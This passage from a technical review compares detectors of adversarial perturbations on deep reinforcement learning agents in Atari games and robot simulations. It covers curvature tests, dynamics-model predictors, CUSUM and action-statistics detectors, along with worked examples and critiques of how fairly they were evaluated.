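A one-dimensional case shows why. Let D = (s − s₀)², whose second derivative is 2, so c = 2. Suppose the slope of f is zero at some point but J″ = −3. Then f″ = −3 + 2 = −1, and the point is a local maximum. After a move of 0.1 in either direction, J's curvature lowers f by 0.015 and D's raises it by 0.010, so the attacker's search would continue. It could stop at a point where the slope of f is also zero but J″ = −1.5, because f″ = 0.5 there.

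The proof gives a lower bound on curvature only for attacked observations, and does not show that clean observations fall below it. A detector needs a gap between the two groups, and the evidence for that gap is experimental. In the Atari games that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested, scores in clean play were mostly negative and close together, while attacked observations scored higher. Their explanation is that training optimises the weights over many observations, so the cost can still curve sharply downwards around any one of them. This makes negative curvature at clean observations possible but not necessary, since the cost for the linear policy above never curves downwards.

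### Attacks that do not fit the assumption

The Carlini-Wagner attack comes closest to the assumed form. The weight on its loss is written w here, since c stands for the bound. Dividing the attack's objective by w gives the loss plus the squared distance over w, so the bound in the proposition becomes c = 2/w. The floor on the curvature is −2 when w = 1 but −200 when w = 0.01, and a clean observation with a curvature of −50 would easily satisfy the latter. The bound therefore helps to tell adversarial observations from clean ones only if the attacker gives the loss enough weight. It also applies to the attack's modified loss, which is not exactly the detector's J.

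No finite c exists for the Elastic Net attack, because its penalty on absolute changes has a sharp corner at zero for every input. A minimum can occur at such a corner however strongly J curves downwards.

Gradient-sign attacks have no distance term, only a budget. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that enforcing a budget implicitly solves a problem of the same form, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the attacker minimizes 1 − x − 1.5x² and x may not exceed 0.1. This function falls all the way to the limit, so its minimum within the budget is at x = 0.1, where the second derivative is −3. A different function could have its minimum at the same point with a second derivative of −300. A minimum at the edge of the budget limits the curvature only along directions that stay within the budget, and an attack that pushes every input to its limit leaves no such direction.

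Yet SO-INRD caught gradient-sign attacks more reliably than Carlini-Wagner or Elastic Net attacks in the 2023 experiments. The proof applies least to gradient-sign attacks, so the detector's success against them must have some other cause.

### Networks made of flat pieces

Most networks for Atari agents pose a more basic difficulty because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of observations into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) proved in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* that, at almost every point, the loss of a network built from ReLUs with standard layers has no negative curvature with respect to its input.

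*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives the Hessian in closed form as W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ, where p is the vector of output probabilities and W holds the slopes of the network's raw scores with respect to each input. For two actions this reduces to p(1 − p) times the curvature of a squared linear function, which is never negative. Yao and colleagues also show that the Hessian has few non-zero eigenvalues, roughly one per output. Pong has six actions, so nearly all of the 28,224 eigenvalues are zero, and the smallest is zero at almost every observation, clean or attacked. Proposition 3.4 remains true for such a policy, but the quantity it bounds does not distinguish clean observations from attacked ones.

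SO-INRD can still produce negative scores, because its step has a finite length and can cross from one linear region into another. Suppose that over a step of length 0.05, the cost rises with slope 2 for the first 0.01 and slope 0.5 after that. The rise predicted from the initial gradient is 0.10 and the actual rise is 0.04, so the score is −0.06 even though neither piece has any curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues similarly argue for finite steps, because the curvature of a ReLU network at a single point can be irrelevant to its behaviour at the scale of attacks.

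The proof also has a finite-step version, though it does not appear in the 2023 paper. Assume that s* minimises f over a neighbourhood large enough to contain the detector's whole step. Then f(s* + η) ≥ f(s*), and if J and D both have gradients at s*, these cancel. Rearranging gives

L(s*, η) ≥ −[D(s* + η) − D(s*) − ∇D(s*)·η] ≥ −(c/2)‖η‖².

The result does not use second derivatives of J, so it also holds for ReLU networks. It bounds the score that the detector actually computes. However, it requires the stronger assumption that the attacker has found the best point in a whole neighbourhood, not merely a point where the search stalls.

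The choice of direction is uncertain too. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen expect the gradient to be correlated with the directions of most negative curvature, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, using finite steps on image classifiers, found that the gradient tends to line up with the direction of largest positive curvature. The average alignment was 0.43 on a scale where 1 means parallel, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors. After further training on adversarial images, it was 0.90. These findings don't rule out negative scores on Atari agents, but they give little reason to expect them.

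The same experiments point to a possible problem with combining detection and robust training. Training on adversarial images made the loss much flatter around clean images. If robust training also flattens an agent's loss, SO-INRD may have less curvature to measure. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested it only on agents trained with a standard method, so whether it would work on robustly trained ones is unknown.

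The paper's quadratic expansion of J mistakenly omits the factor ½ in front of ηᵀHη, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues include. An eigenvalue calculated from the score with the paper's formula will therefore be half the true value. The mistake does not affect the alarms, because the algorithm computes L directly from the costs without using the expansion.

### The score also depends on the size of the gradient

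The detector's step raises a further problem, as the following derivation shows. The derivation is not part of Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's analysis.

The vector sign(∇J) has n entries of +1 or −1, so its length is √n. Dividing by the gradient's length gives a step of length ε√n/‖∇J‖. Let κ be the curvature of J along this direction. For a step short enough for the quadratic approximation to hold,

L ≈ ½ · κ · ε² · n / ‖∇J‖².

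The score therefore measures curvature divided by the squared length of the gradient, so doubling the gradient's length has the same effect as cutting the curvature to a quarter. For example, with n = 28,224, ε = 0.01 and κ = −0.5, the score is −0.71 if the gradient has length 1 and −0.18 if it has length 2.

Dividing by the gradient's length lets the detector compare observations at steps with similar predicted effects. The rise in loss predicted from the gradient is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries divided by its length, which does not change if the whole gradient is scaled up or down.

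Scores can differ even when the curvature is the same, because the score also depends on the gradient's length. In the two-action policy, that length is the probability of the action not chosen times the length of the weight vector. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves the two actions almost equally probable, so the gradient is relatively long. If the curvature along the step is negative and stays the same, the longer gradient moves the score up towards zero. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen observed this pattern and attributed it to curvature. The gradient's length can't fully explain the gap in scores, because attacks that stop near the boundary were harder to detect, but it may account for part of it.

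When the policy is very confident, the gradient is tiny and the step becomes very large. If the two-number policy chose "up" with probability 99%, each input would move by 2.0 instead of 0.053, and the score would be about 9.3 instead of 0.017. With a step that long, the score no longer measures the curvature near the observation. A network's response may level off well before the end of such a step, and whether real agents are ever this confident depends on how they turn their estimates of future reward into probabilities. Even so, designers would benefit from recording the gradient's length alongside the score.

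*Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024) avoids this dependence in a method for training image classifiers. It scales the gradient to length 1 before multiplying it by a fixed step size, so every step has the same length. Running SO-INRD with such a step on the same attacked games would show how much of its success comes from curvature.

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published that comparison or a replication of the 2023 results. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites the detector but focuses on diagnosing how policies make decisions. The 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues describes detectors that use other methods, such as modelling an agent's sequences of actions or applying principal component analysis to robot path planning. The closest later work, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution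 Detection* (2026), addresses a different task and examines whether the curvature of a network's loss can reveal inputs unlike its training data. If unfamiliar observations also change the curvature that SO-INRD measures, the detector could raise false alarms when the agent enters a new part of a game.

### A calibration and three decisions

The numbers in this example are invented. A designer sets ε = 0.02, lets the agent play 10,000 frames without interference and records each frame's score. The mean is −0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.20. Exactly 100 frames lie more than 3.1 standard deviations from the mean, so t = 3.1 gives a false positive rate of 1% on these frames. The detector then raises an alarm for any score below −1.42 or above −0.18.

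Three later frames give the following results:

| | Clean frame | Attacked frame A | Attacked frame B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top action | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Its probability after the step | 45% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost before the step | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Rise predicted by the gradient | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Cost after the step | 0.80 | 2.12 | 1.20 |
| Score L | −0.81 | 0.33 | −0.32 |
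| Standard deviations from the clean mean | 0.0 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Alarm | No | Yes | No |

In the clean frame, the loss rises by about half as much as the gradient predicts, which is normal for this agent. In frame A, it rises by more than predicted, and the detector raises an alarm. Frame B's score is also higher than usual, but not high enough to trigger an alarm. Lowering t to 2.3 would catch it but would also cause more false alarms.

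The designer could also drop the lower limit. The theory predicts that attacks raise the score, so flagging clean frames below −1.42 uses up part of the 1% false-alarm allowance without helping to catch those attacks. If 40 of the 100 flagged clean frames were below the lower limit, a detector with only an upper limit could lower that limit until 100 clean frames exceeded it instead of 60. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen keep both limits, so their detector also flags observations with unusually low scores.

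## Detecting attacks by predicting what the agent should see

SO-INRD checks each observation on its own, but each one follows from the one before, the agent's action and the rules of the environment. If the ball in Pong is at height 40, then 42, then 44, it should be near 46 in the next frame, and a paddle that has just received the command "up" should be a little higher. A network trained on clean play can learn to predict the whole next observation, and a detector can compare the prediction with what the agent receives.

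Comparing the predicted frame with the observed one is difficult because the attacks change so little. Lin and colleagues tested attacks that altered each pixel by at most 0.003, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. A predictor that slightly blurs the edge of the ball makes larger errors than that even without an attack, so subtracting one frame from the other reveals little. Designers therefore have to choose carefully what to compare.

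### Comparing the policy's responses

Lin and colleagues' method, visual foresight, replaces the newest real frame in the policy's input with the predicted frame. It then compares the policy's action probabilities for the real and the predicted input, and raises an alarm if their ℓ₁ distance (the sum of the absolute differences) exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the predicted frame gives "up", "stay" and "down" probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. A clean frame might give 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which is a distance of 0.10 from the prediction. An attacked frame might give 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, a distance of 1.20 out of a possible 2. An attack on the policy has to change these probabilities to do any harm, so the detector measures the harmful effect directly. Prediction errors in parts of the picture that the policy ignores don't affect the distance.

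They tested the method on five Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man) with three policies per game. For each game they trained the predictor on a million frames of clean play, in which the agent made a random move 30% of the time. The random moves help because an attacked agent also makes bad moves, and the predictor must predict what follows them. They attacked the agents with FGSM, its iterated version and Carlini-Wagner, altering each frame with probability one half.

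In all five games, visual foresight did better than three detectors designed for single images. Lin and colleagues show this with curves of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the true positive rate), but they don't give summary figures. One of the rival detectors was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It had the same architecture and amount of training data as the frame predictor but no information about actions, so the comparison suggests that the sequence of frames and actions helped.

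Two features of the test make the results look better than they would in use. Lin and colleagues counted an attacked frame as a positive only if the attack changed the agent's action. This is reasonable because the other attacked frames do no immediate harm, but it favours a detector that measures changes in the action probabilities. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has a precision of 95% when half the frames are attacked, 67% when one in ten is, and 15% when one in a hundred is.

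Lin and colleagues also found that better prediction led to better detection when they compared snapshots of the Pong predictor from six stages of its training. They consider the method suitable for games and controlled robot workplaces, but expect difficulty in open surroundings, where appearances vary and the immediate future is uncertain.

An attacker may also alter the predictor's own input. When an attacker altered 200 frames in a row, the distance between the two sets of probabilities stayed high, but these attacks computed a new change for every frame. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) rebuilt visual foresight and tested it against universal perturbations, fixed patterns that an attacker computes once and adds to every observation. With a budget of 0.01, every attack made an undefended Pong agent lose by about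 20 points or more. With visual foresight, which also replaces the agent's action after an alarm, the agent won 21–0 under FGSM. It roughly drew under two universal attacks, with average returns of 0.7 and 0.4, and still lost 0–21 under a third.

These returns don't show whether detection or the replacement actions failed, and Tekgul and Marchal don't isolate the cause. Detection may have failed because the predicted frame replaces only the newest frame in the policy's input. The older frames carry the fixed pattern in both inputs, so the policy may make the same mistake on both, which would keep the distance small. This could happen even if, as Lin and colleagues argued, an attack on the policy would not fool the predictor.

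Tekgul and Marchal also had to set the threshold at 0.01 to get the best detection and recovery, and they warn that a low threshold can cause many false alarms. In Freeway, the defence reduced the agent's return from 34 to 32 when there was no attack. The threshold may have to be low because of the type of agent. These agents estimate the future reward of each action, and a formula called softmax turns the estimates into probabilities. For example, estimates of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.97 give three nearly equal probabilities. An attack that swaps the highest and lowest estimates changes the agent's action but changes the distance by only 0.02.

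### Reconstructing a robot's sensor readings

A walking robot has far fewer inputs than an Atari agent, and researchers usually allow larger changes to them, so a detector can compare the readings directly. Xiong and colleagues do this with a GRU-VAE. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) carries a memory of earlier observations from one step to the next. The variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the sequence into a short random code z and reconstructs the current observation from it. Training on clean play maximises

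E[log p(oₜ | z)] − KL(q(z | oₜ, history) ‖ prior).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes that are far from a reference distribution, called the prior. It is the KL divergence between the distribution of codes for this observation and the prior. The prior's centre is normally fixed at zero, but here the network learns it from the sequence.

The detector takes in the observations up to and including the current one, but not the actions. Its score is the largest difference between any reading and its reconstruction. Because the input includes the current observation, a network that reconstructs too well would reproduce the attack as well. A network that reconstructs badly would make large errors even on clean observations, which raises the detection threshold. For the Humanoid robot, which has 376 readings, the threshold has to be higher than the largest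 of 376 errors at nearly every clean step.

Xiong and colleagues trained the detector on 10 million clean observations for each of three robots and 20 million for each of two others. They tested it on two policies per robot and four attacks, with budgets from 0.075 to 0.15. Accuracy in clean play was at least 95%, so in the worst case about 50 observations in a run of 1,000 raised a false alarm. Under attack, the detector missed fewer than 4% of altered observations, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.94 in all but two cases.

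Both exceptions involved one Hopper policy, with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.88. The detector missed almost nothing there, so false alarms must have lowered the scores. With perfect recall, an F1 of 0.82 means a precision of 69%, so about three in ten alarms are false. Even a detector with a false positive rate of 5% would have that precision if the attacker altered one observation in ten.

Xiong and colleagues used two attacks to train the network that repairs observations. One pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its normal choice, and the other minimises the estimated future reward. They also used attacked data to set the detector's threshold, first bringing the share of missed attacks close to zero and then maximising the F1 score. Neither can be measured without attacks, so under the strict definition the detector's calibration is not attack-agnostic, although its training is.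 Its detection rates might be lower if the threshold were set on clean play alone.

### Predicting the next state and its uncertainty

Some prediction errors come from chance in the environment. Suppose an enemy appears at position −1 or +1 with equal probability. A network that minimises its average squared error predicts 0 and is wrong by 1 every time, so an attack that moves the enemy by 0.1 is hard to notice. A detector for such an environment needs a model that predicts a range of outcomes.

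Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced a dynamics model called PEDM in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It consists of five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the same clean data. Each network takes the current state and action and predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution for every number in the next state. The variance represents randomness in the next state, while disagreement between the networks shows where they have had too little training data.

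After each action, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and compares them with the state that actually follows. Its score is the smallest mean squared error among the 1,000. Haider and colleagues found that the minimum worked better than the mean, median or maximum, since a transition counts as normal if even one prediction is correct. However, when the predictions vary widely, one may happen to match an abnormal transition and give it a low score.

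Haider and colleagues changed a simulated robot's mass, applied outside forces to it, or altered its actions before they took effect. They did not test adversarial attacks. The table shows areas under the ROC curve, averaged over these disturbances.

| Detector and disturbance | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM, severe | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Best other detector, severe | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
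| Variance of PEDM's predictions alone, severe | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| PEDM, minor | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The third row shows that a detector can't rely on the spread of the predictions. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes, so they agree even when they are all wrong. The detector has to check the predictions against what happens.

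PEDM did no better than chance at detecting minor disturbances, which changed the robot or its actions by about 1%. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because these disturbances hardly affected the agent's return. That reasoning doesn't apply to adversarial observations, because an attacker looks for small changes that reduce the return a lot.

PEDM also did well on an existing set of sensor faults. For random sensor noise, the area was at least 0.99 in all seven environments. For slow sensor drift it was only 0.57 in CartPole and 0.65 in HalfCheetah. Haider and colleagues point out that drift also did the least damage to the return. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests a second reason. Suppose the true state follows sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ and the agent sees sₜ + δₜ. A perfect model that starts from the false observation makes the error

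δₜ₊₁ − Aδₜ.

With a single reading, A = 0.98 and a constant offset of 0.05, the error is 0.001. If the offset switches between +0.05 and −0.05 at every step, the error is 0.099. An offset that appears suddenly and then stays constant causes one large error followed by tiny ones. Using a dynamics model therefore works much better for detecting changes in the falsification than for detecting the falsification itself, provided that the state changes slowly from one step to the next.

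Setting the threshold was also hard. Haider and colleagues tried the largest score from five clean episodes, which gave an F1 of 0.92 in CartPole but only 0.60 in HalfCheetah, where episodes are longer and so contain more extreme scores. Using the mean clean score instead raised the F1 in HalfCheetah to 0.83, but a threshold that low also flags a large share of clean transitions.

### Adding up small deviations

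PEDM's alarm rule treats every transition separately, although an attack may raise many scores in a row without making any one of them extreme. The cumulative sum rule (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, adds up such small deviations. Let zₜ be the detection score minus its clean mean, divided by its clean standard deviation. The rule keeps a running total,

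Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

and raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes the total shrink in normal play, and the total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay the response to an attack. The following invented series has k = 0.5 and h = 4, and the attack starts at step 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
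| Score z | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Running total C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at step 9, the fifth step of the attack. A single-step threshold of 2.33, which gives a 1% false positive rate for normally distributed scores, would miss the attack because no score in the series reaches it.

If an attack raises the average score by d, the total grows by about d − k per step and reaches the limit after about h/(d − k) steps. A shift smaller than k produces no steady growth. For independent, normally distributed scores, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 340 steps when h = 4, or three to four in a Pong game of 1,250 frames. Raising h to 8 reduces the rate to one in about 19,000 steps but increases the delay before detecting an attack with d = 1.4 from about four steps to nine.

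Real prediction errors are not independent. They may rise for many steps when a robot's foot touches the ground, and CUSUM adds up these errors just as it would those from an attack. CUSUM also helps little against a constant offset that causes one large error and then almost none.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested CUSUM on sensor and actuator faults, though not in combination with PEDM. CUSUM applied directly to the state readings was one of the weakest of fifteen detectors. The paper also applied CUSUM to the scores of DEXTER, a detector from *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). DEXTER computes statistics for each state reading over a window of recent steps. It then uses an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits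 of the data separate that window from clean ones. Adding CUSUM increased DEXTER's area under the ROC curve from 0.944 to 0.977 in HalfCheetah but lowered it from 0.958 to 0.927 in Humanoid. The average over six environments fell slightly, from 0.905 to 0.900.

### Watching the actions

Tekgul and Marchal's own detector, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³), uses only the agent's actions, not its observations. They reason that a trained agent's actions tend to follow one another in a consistent pattern, and that an attack disrupts this pattern.

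AD³ uses 12 clean games to estimate the probability of each action given the previous one. During play, it estimates the same probabilities for the current game and measures their KL divergence from the normal ones. Suppose that after "up", the agent normally chooses "up", "stay" and "down" with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. If the probabilities in the current game are 0.75, 0.13 and 0.12, the divergence is 0.008. If they are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, it is 0.42. The designer sets the threshold using the divergences measured in another 24 clean games. AD³ raises an alarm if the divergence stays high during a window of play.

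The detector can't identify an attack right away, because a table based on only a few actions differs from the normal one in every game. In Pong it ignores the first 400 steps and then uses windows of 200 steps. In Tekgul and Marchal's test, the alarm always came before the agent had lost the game, but this delay is too long for a robot that can fall within a few steps.

They tested AD³ with three types of agent and five attacks (FGSM and four based on universal perturbations), running ten games for each combination of agent and attack. It achieved perfect precision and recall in all 15 combinations in Pong and in 12 of 15 in Freeway, where recall fell to 0.5 for one attack that changed few of the agent's actions. The perfect scores are rough estimates, because ten successes in ten games are compatible with a true detection rate of about 75%.

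Breakout was harder because an attacked agent can lose within 112 steps, before the table has settled. For one agent, AD³ caught four of the attacks every time, but its precision was 0.7. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked games, AD³ raised a false alarm in about four out of ten clean games. Against the fifth attack, which changed only 20% to 30% of the actions, both precision and recall were 0.2.

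AD³ learns its table and threshold from clean games, but Tekgul and Marchal chose its other settings, such as window length, by searching for the best F1 score in each game. That search requires attacked games, so the calibration is not strictly attack-agnostic, and someone with only clean recordings would have to choose these settings another way. The settings also differ widely between games, with windows of 200 steps in Pong and 40 in Breakout.

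### Detectors for unfamiliar situations

PEDM and DEXTER are out-of-distribution detectors, which flag any departure from training conditions. They were designed mostly to detect faults and changes in the environment, but falsified observations also depart from training conditions.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between an agent reaching a state it rarely met in training and an environment starting to behave differently. It argues that methods like PEDM can detect changed behaviour but can't identify unfamiliar states. For instance, an attack may drive a Pong paddle into a corner it never visited in training while the ball still bounces as usual. If the model predicts the bounce correctly, there is no prediction error to trigger an alarm.

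Their own detector combines a variational autoencoder that learns the environment's transitions with conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds that guarantees a limit on false positives. In its basic form, conformal prediction ranks the scores from clean play. With 999 clean scores, a threshold at the 990th smallest keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%, whatever their distribution. The guarantee requires new clean scores to be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, which is doubtful for neighbouring frames of the same game. It also doesn't cover the share of attacks that the detector catches.

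That share is hard to measure fairly because prediction errors drift even during clean episodes. Researchers often start a disturbance partway through an episode and compare the scores before and after, but drift can then make a detector appear to respond to a disturbance that has no effect. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each disturbed step with the same step of a clean episode that started identically. In their earlier *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), this reduced one detector's area under the ROC curve from 0.90 to 0.54. In their later study, the before-and-after comparison made eight of the fifteen detectors seem to detect disturbances in completely clean episodes.

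That study covers six environments with ten policies each. The faults were random sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. The table gives areas under the ROC curve using the matched comparison:

| Detector | Humanoid | Breakout | Average of six environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.958 |
| PEDM | 0.981 | 0.805 | 0.917 |
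| Error of a single predictor | 0.958 | 0.821 | 0.911 |
| DEXTER | 0.958 | 0.838 | 0.905 |
| DEXTER with CUSUM | 0.927 | 0.791 | 0.900 |
| CUSUM on state readings | 0.877 | 0.585 | 0.740 |

Mittag and colleagues' method, ACTI, uses one model to predict the next state from the current one and another to recover the current state from the next. It compares how well the two models fit, measures how far the result is from the clean average at that step of an episode, and averages this difference over the last 20 steps. ACTI takes 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for PEDM. Speed is also the stated aim of *DEEDEE* (2025), another detector of changed dynamics.

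The second model was unnecessary. Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward model, which did about as well on the area under the ROC curve and responded sooner. Most of the improvement came from averaging over 20 steps, which added 0.040 to the area at medium severity. Comparing each score with the clean average for its step added 0.009. Other attack detectors could easily use both methods, although averaging delays the alarm and the step-by-step comparison works best when episodes follow a similar course.

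Information about the agent's actions added only 0.010. These detectors rely on the idea that actions link successive observations, so one would expect a larger gain. The gain was probably small because a trained agent usually takes the same action in the same state, so a model given the state can already infer the action.

Even ACTI, the best detector in the table, would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, it had to flag about 13% of the clean ones, or about 130 in a clean episode of 1,000 steps. All the detectors did worse in Breakout than in Humanoid, and Breakout was the only one of the six environments with image observations. Researchers have tested many adversarial attacks on Atari agents, which also observe images.

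Mittag and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so these figures don't measure how well the detectors would catch changes chosen to be small and harmful. The detectors did respond to ordinary faults, so an operator can't tell from an alarm alone whether a sensor has failed or someone is attacking the agent. Harmless changes can also trigger alarms. For example, a robot carrying a heavier load than in training will move differently from its model's predictions, even if it copes well. Adding recordings with heavier loads to the clean data would prevent those alarms, but a detector that treats a wider range of movements as normal may also miss more of an attacker's changes.

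## Testing one detector against many kinds of attack

The published results for these detectors are hard to compare. Xiong and colleagues set their threshold using attacked data, Lin and colleagues counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, and Tekgul and Marchal scored whole games instead of individual frames. A fair comparison requires the same procedure for every detector and attack.

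### One threshold for every attack

Before running any attacks, the tester records the detector's scores in clean play and sets a threshold for a chosen false positive rate. The threshold then stays the same for every attack. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score against each attack would give the detector information it won't have in use.

The tester should measure the false positive rate on clean episodes that were not used for calibration. A thousand new frames are barely enough. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%, and the uncertainty is larger in practice because neighbouring frames resemble each other. The tester should also record alarms on unaltered frames just after an attack, when the agent may be in a state it never reached in clean play.

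The tester keeps the threshold fixed and varies the attack family and the perturbation budget. Most attacks are easier to detect when they change the observation more. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and an attack at its full budget raises the average score by 4. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches 95% of attacked frames. If halving the budget halves the shift, it catches 37% at half the budget and 9% at a quarter. A paper could report any of these figures as the detection rate for that attack. It should also report the agent's return at each budget, because missing an attack matters little if the attack does no harm.

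The tester then repeats the test on other games and policies. Each one needs its own clean recording, but the rule for setting the threshold and all other settings should stay the same. AD³ as published would not meet this requirement, because its window length varies by game.

Some of the test attacks should be computed against a different policy from the one being defended. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations computed against one reinforcement learning algorithm also harm agents trained with others. The curvature test assumes that an adversarial observation lies near a local optimum of the defended policy's loss, but an observation optimised against another network need not. A detector could therefore perform worse against these transferred attacks than against attacks computed on the defended policy.

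### Which attacks count

Some altered frames don't change the agent's action, and the detection rate depends on whether the tester counts these failed attacks. Suppose an attack alters 1,000 frames and changes the action in 700 of them. A detector that flags 630 of the successes and 60 of the failures has a true positive rate of 90% if the tester counts only successes and 69% if the tester counts all altered frames. Including failures can also raise the rate. A detector that flags 350 of the successes and 280 of the failures scores 63% overall, but misses half of the attacks that change the agent's action.

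In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) proposed discarding every altered image that fails to fool the image classifier, and *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) follows the same rule. The natural equivalent for an agent is to discard altered observations that leave its action unchanged. This isn't quite enough in Pong, where the six actions have only three distinct effects, so an attack can swap one "up" action for the other without affecting the game.

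Granese and colleagues also use a stricter definition of successful detection. They attack each image in several ways at once, with the same norm and budget, and count it as detected only if the detector flags every version that fooled the classifier. They argue that testing with a single attack overstates the detector's performance because it assumes the defender knows which attack will be used.

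A small experiment of theirs shows how little has to change for a detector to fail. They drew 300 points from each of two overlapping clouds, trained a classifier to separate them and attacked it with PGD, the iterated gradient-sign method. One version of the attack used the usual cross-entropy loss, which pushed points to the wrong side of the boundary. The other used a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, which pushed them towards the boundary itself. A detector trained on the first version was 71% accurate on it and 62% on the second. A detector trained on the second fell from 87% to 63%. (The second version also had a larger budget, 5 against 1.2, so the loss function was not the only difference.)

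On real images under the strict rule, detectors trained on attack examples did about as well as detectors built from clean images alone. This result supports attack-agnostic design, though it comes from tests on classifiers, and the detectors mostly did poorly.

### Six attacks on seven games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen published the main comparison for agents in 2023. They trained agents on seven Atari games with double DQN, a method that learns to estimate the future reward of each action, and attacked them in six ways. They compared their curvature test, SO-INRD, with the two noise tests described earlier, FO-INRD and the odds test of Roth and colleagues. All rates are per frame, and the false positive rate was 1% throughout. The table gives the lowest and highest true positive rates across the seven games, with the mean, calculated from their figures, in brackets.

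| Attack | SO-INRD | FO-INRD | Odds test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.994–1.0 (0.998) | 0.413–0.990 (0.771) | 0.264–0.911 (0.619) |
| MI-FGSM | 0.910–1.0 (0.983) | 0.470–0.991 (0.815) | 0.499–0.929 (0.685) |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.865–1.0 (0.964) | 0.574–0.997 (0.805) | 0.517–0.925 (0.712) |
| DeepFool | 0.860–0.996 (0.929) | 0.268–0.936 (0.770) | 0.234–0.611 (0.435) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.713–0.988 (0.855) | 0.119–0.785 (0.549) | 0.004–0.118 (0.036) |
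| Elastic Net | 0.687–0.943 (0.800) | 0.212–0.743 (0.503) | 0.014–0.210 (0.101) |

SO-INRD had the highest detection rate in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack. FO-INRD did slightly better in the other two, which were Nesterov attacks on Alien and Seaquest. The odds test performed very poorly against Carlini-Wagner. In Seaquest it flagged 0.4% of the attacked frames, a lower rate than the 1% of clean frames it flags by design.

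SO-INRD's detection rate depended almost as much on the game as on the attack, so testing only on RoadRunner would have made the detector look more reliable than it was. In RoadRunner, it detected at least 94.3% of frames under every attack. In Seaquest, it detected 72.3% under Carlini-Wagner and 68.7% under Elastic Net.

The strict rule of Granese and colleagues lowers the Seaquest result further. The detector can't catch all six attacks on a frame more often than it catches the hardest one, so the rate is at most 69%. It would be 40% if the detector's misses were independent, and as low as 20% if they never fell on the same frame. These figures assume that every attack succeeds on every frame. The rule is harsh on the detector because it treats the attacker as always picking an attack that evades detection when one exists, which an attacker who doesn't know the detector can't do reliably.

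The ranking also depends on the false positive rate. In Robotank, the odds test did better than FO-INRD and approached SO-INRD at high false positive rates, except against Carlini-Wagner and Elastic Net. The odds test is better than it appears in the table, although such high rates would cause too many false alarms in play.

The comparison meets some of the conditions for a sound test by setting the threshold on clean play and varying the attack and the game. But every agent learned by the same method, and the main results don't compare several perturbation budgets. The paper also doesn't specify whether failed attacks count as positives. This matters most for the gradient-sign attacks, which alter a frame whether or not the action changes, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for an observation that does change it.

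### Why smallest-change attacks are harder to detect

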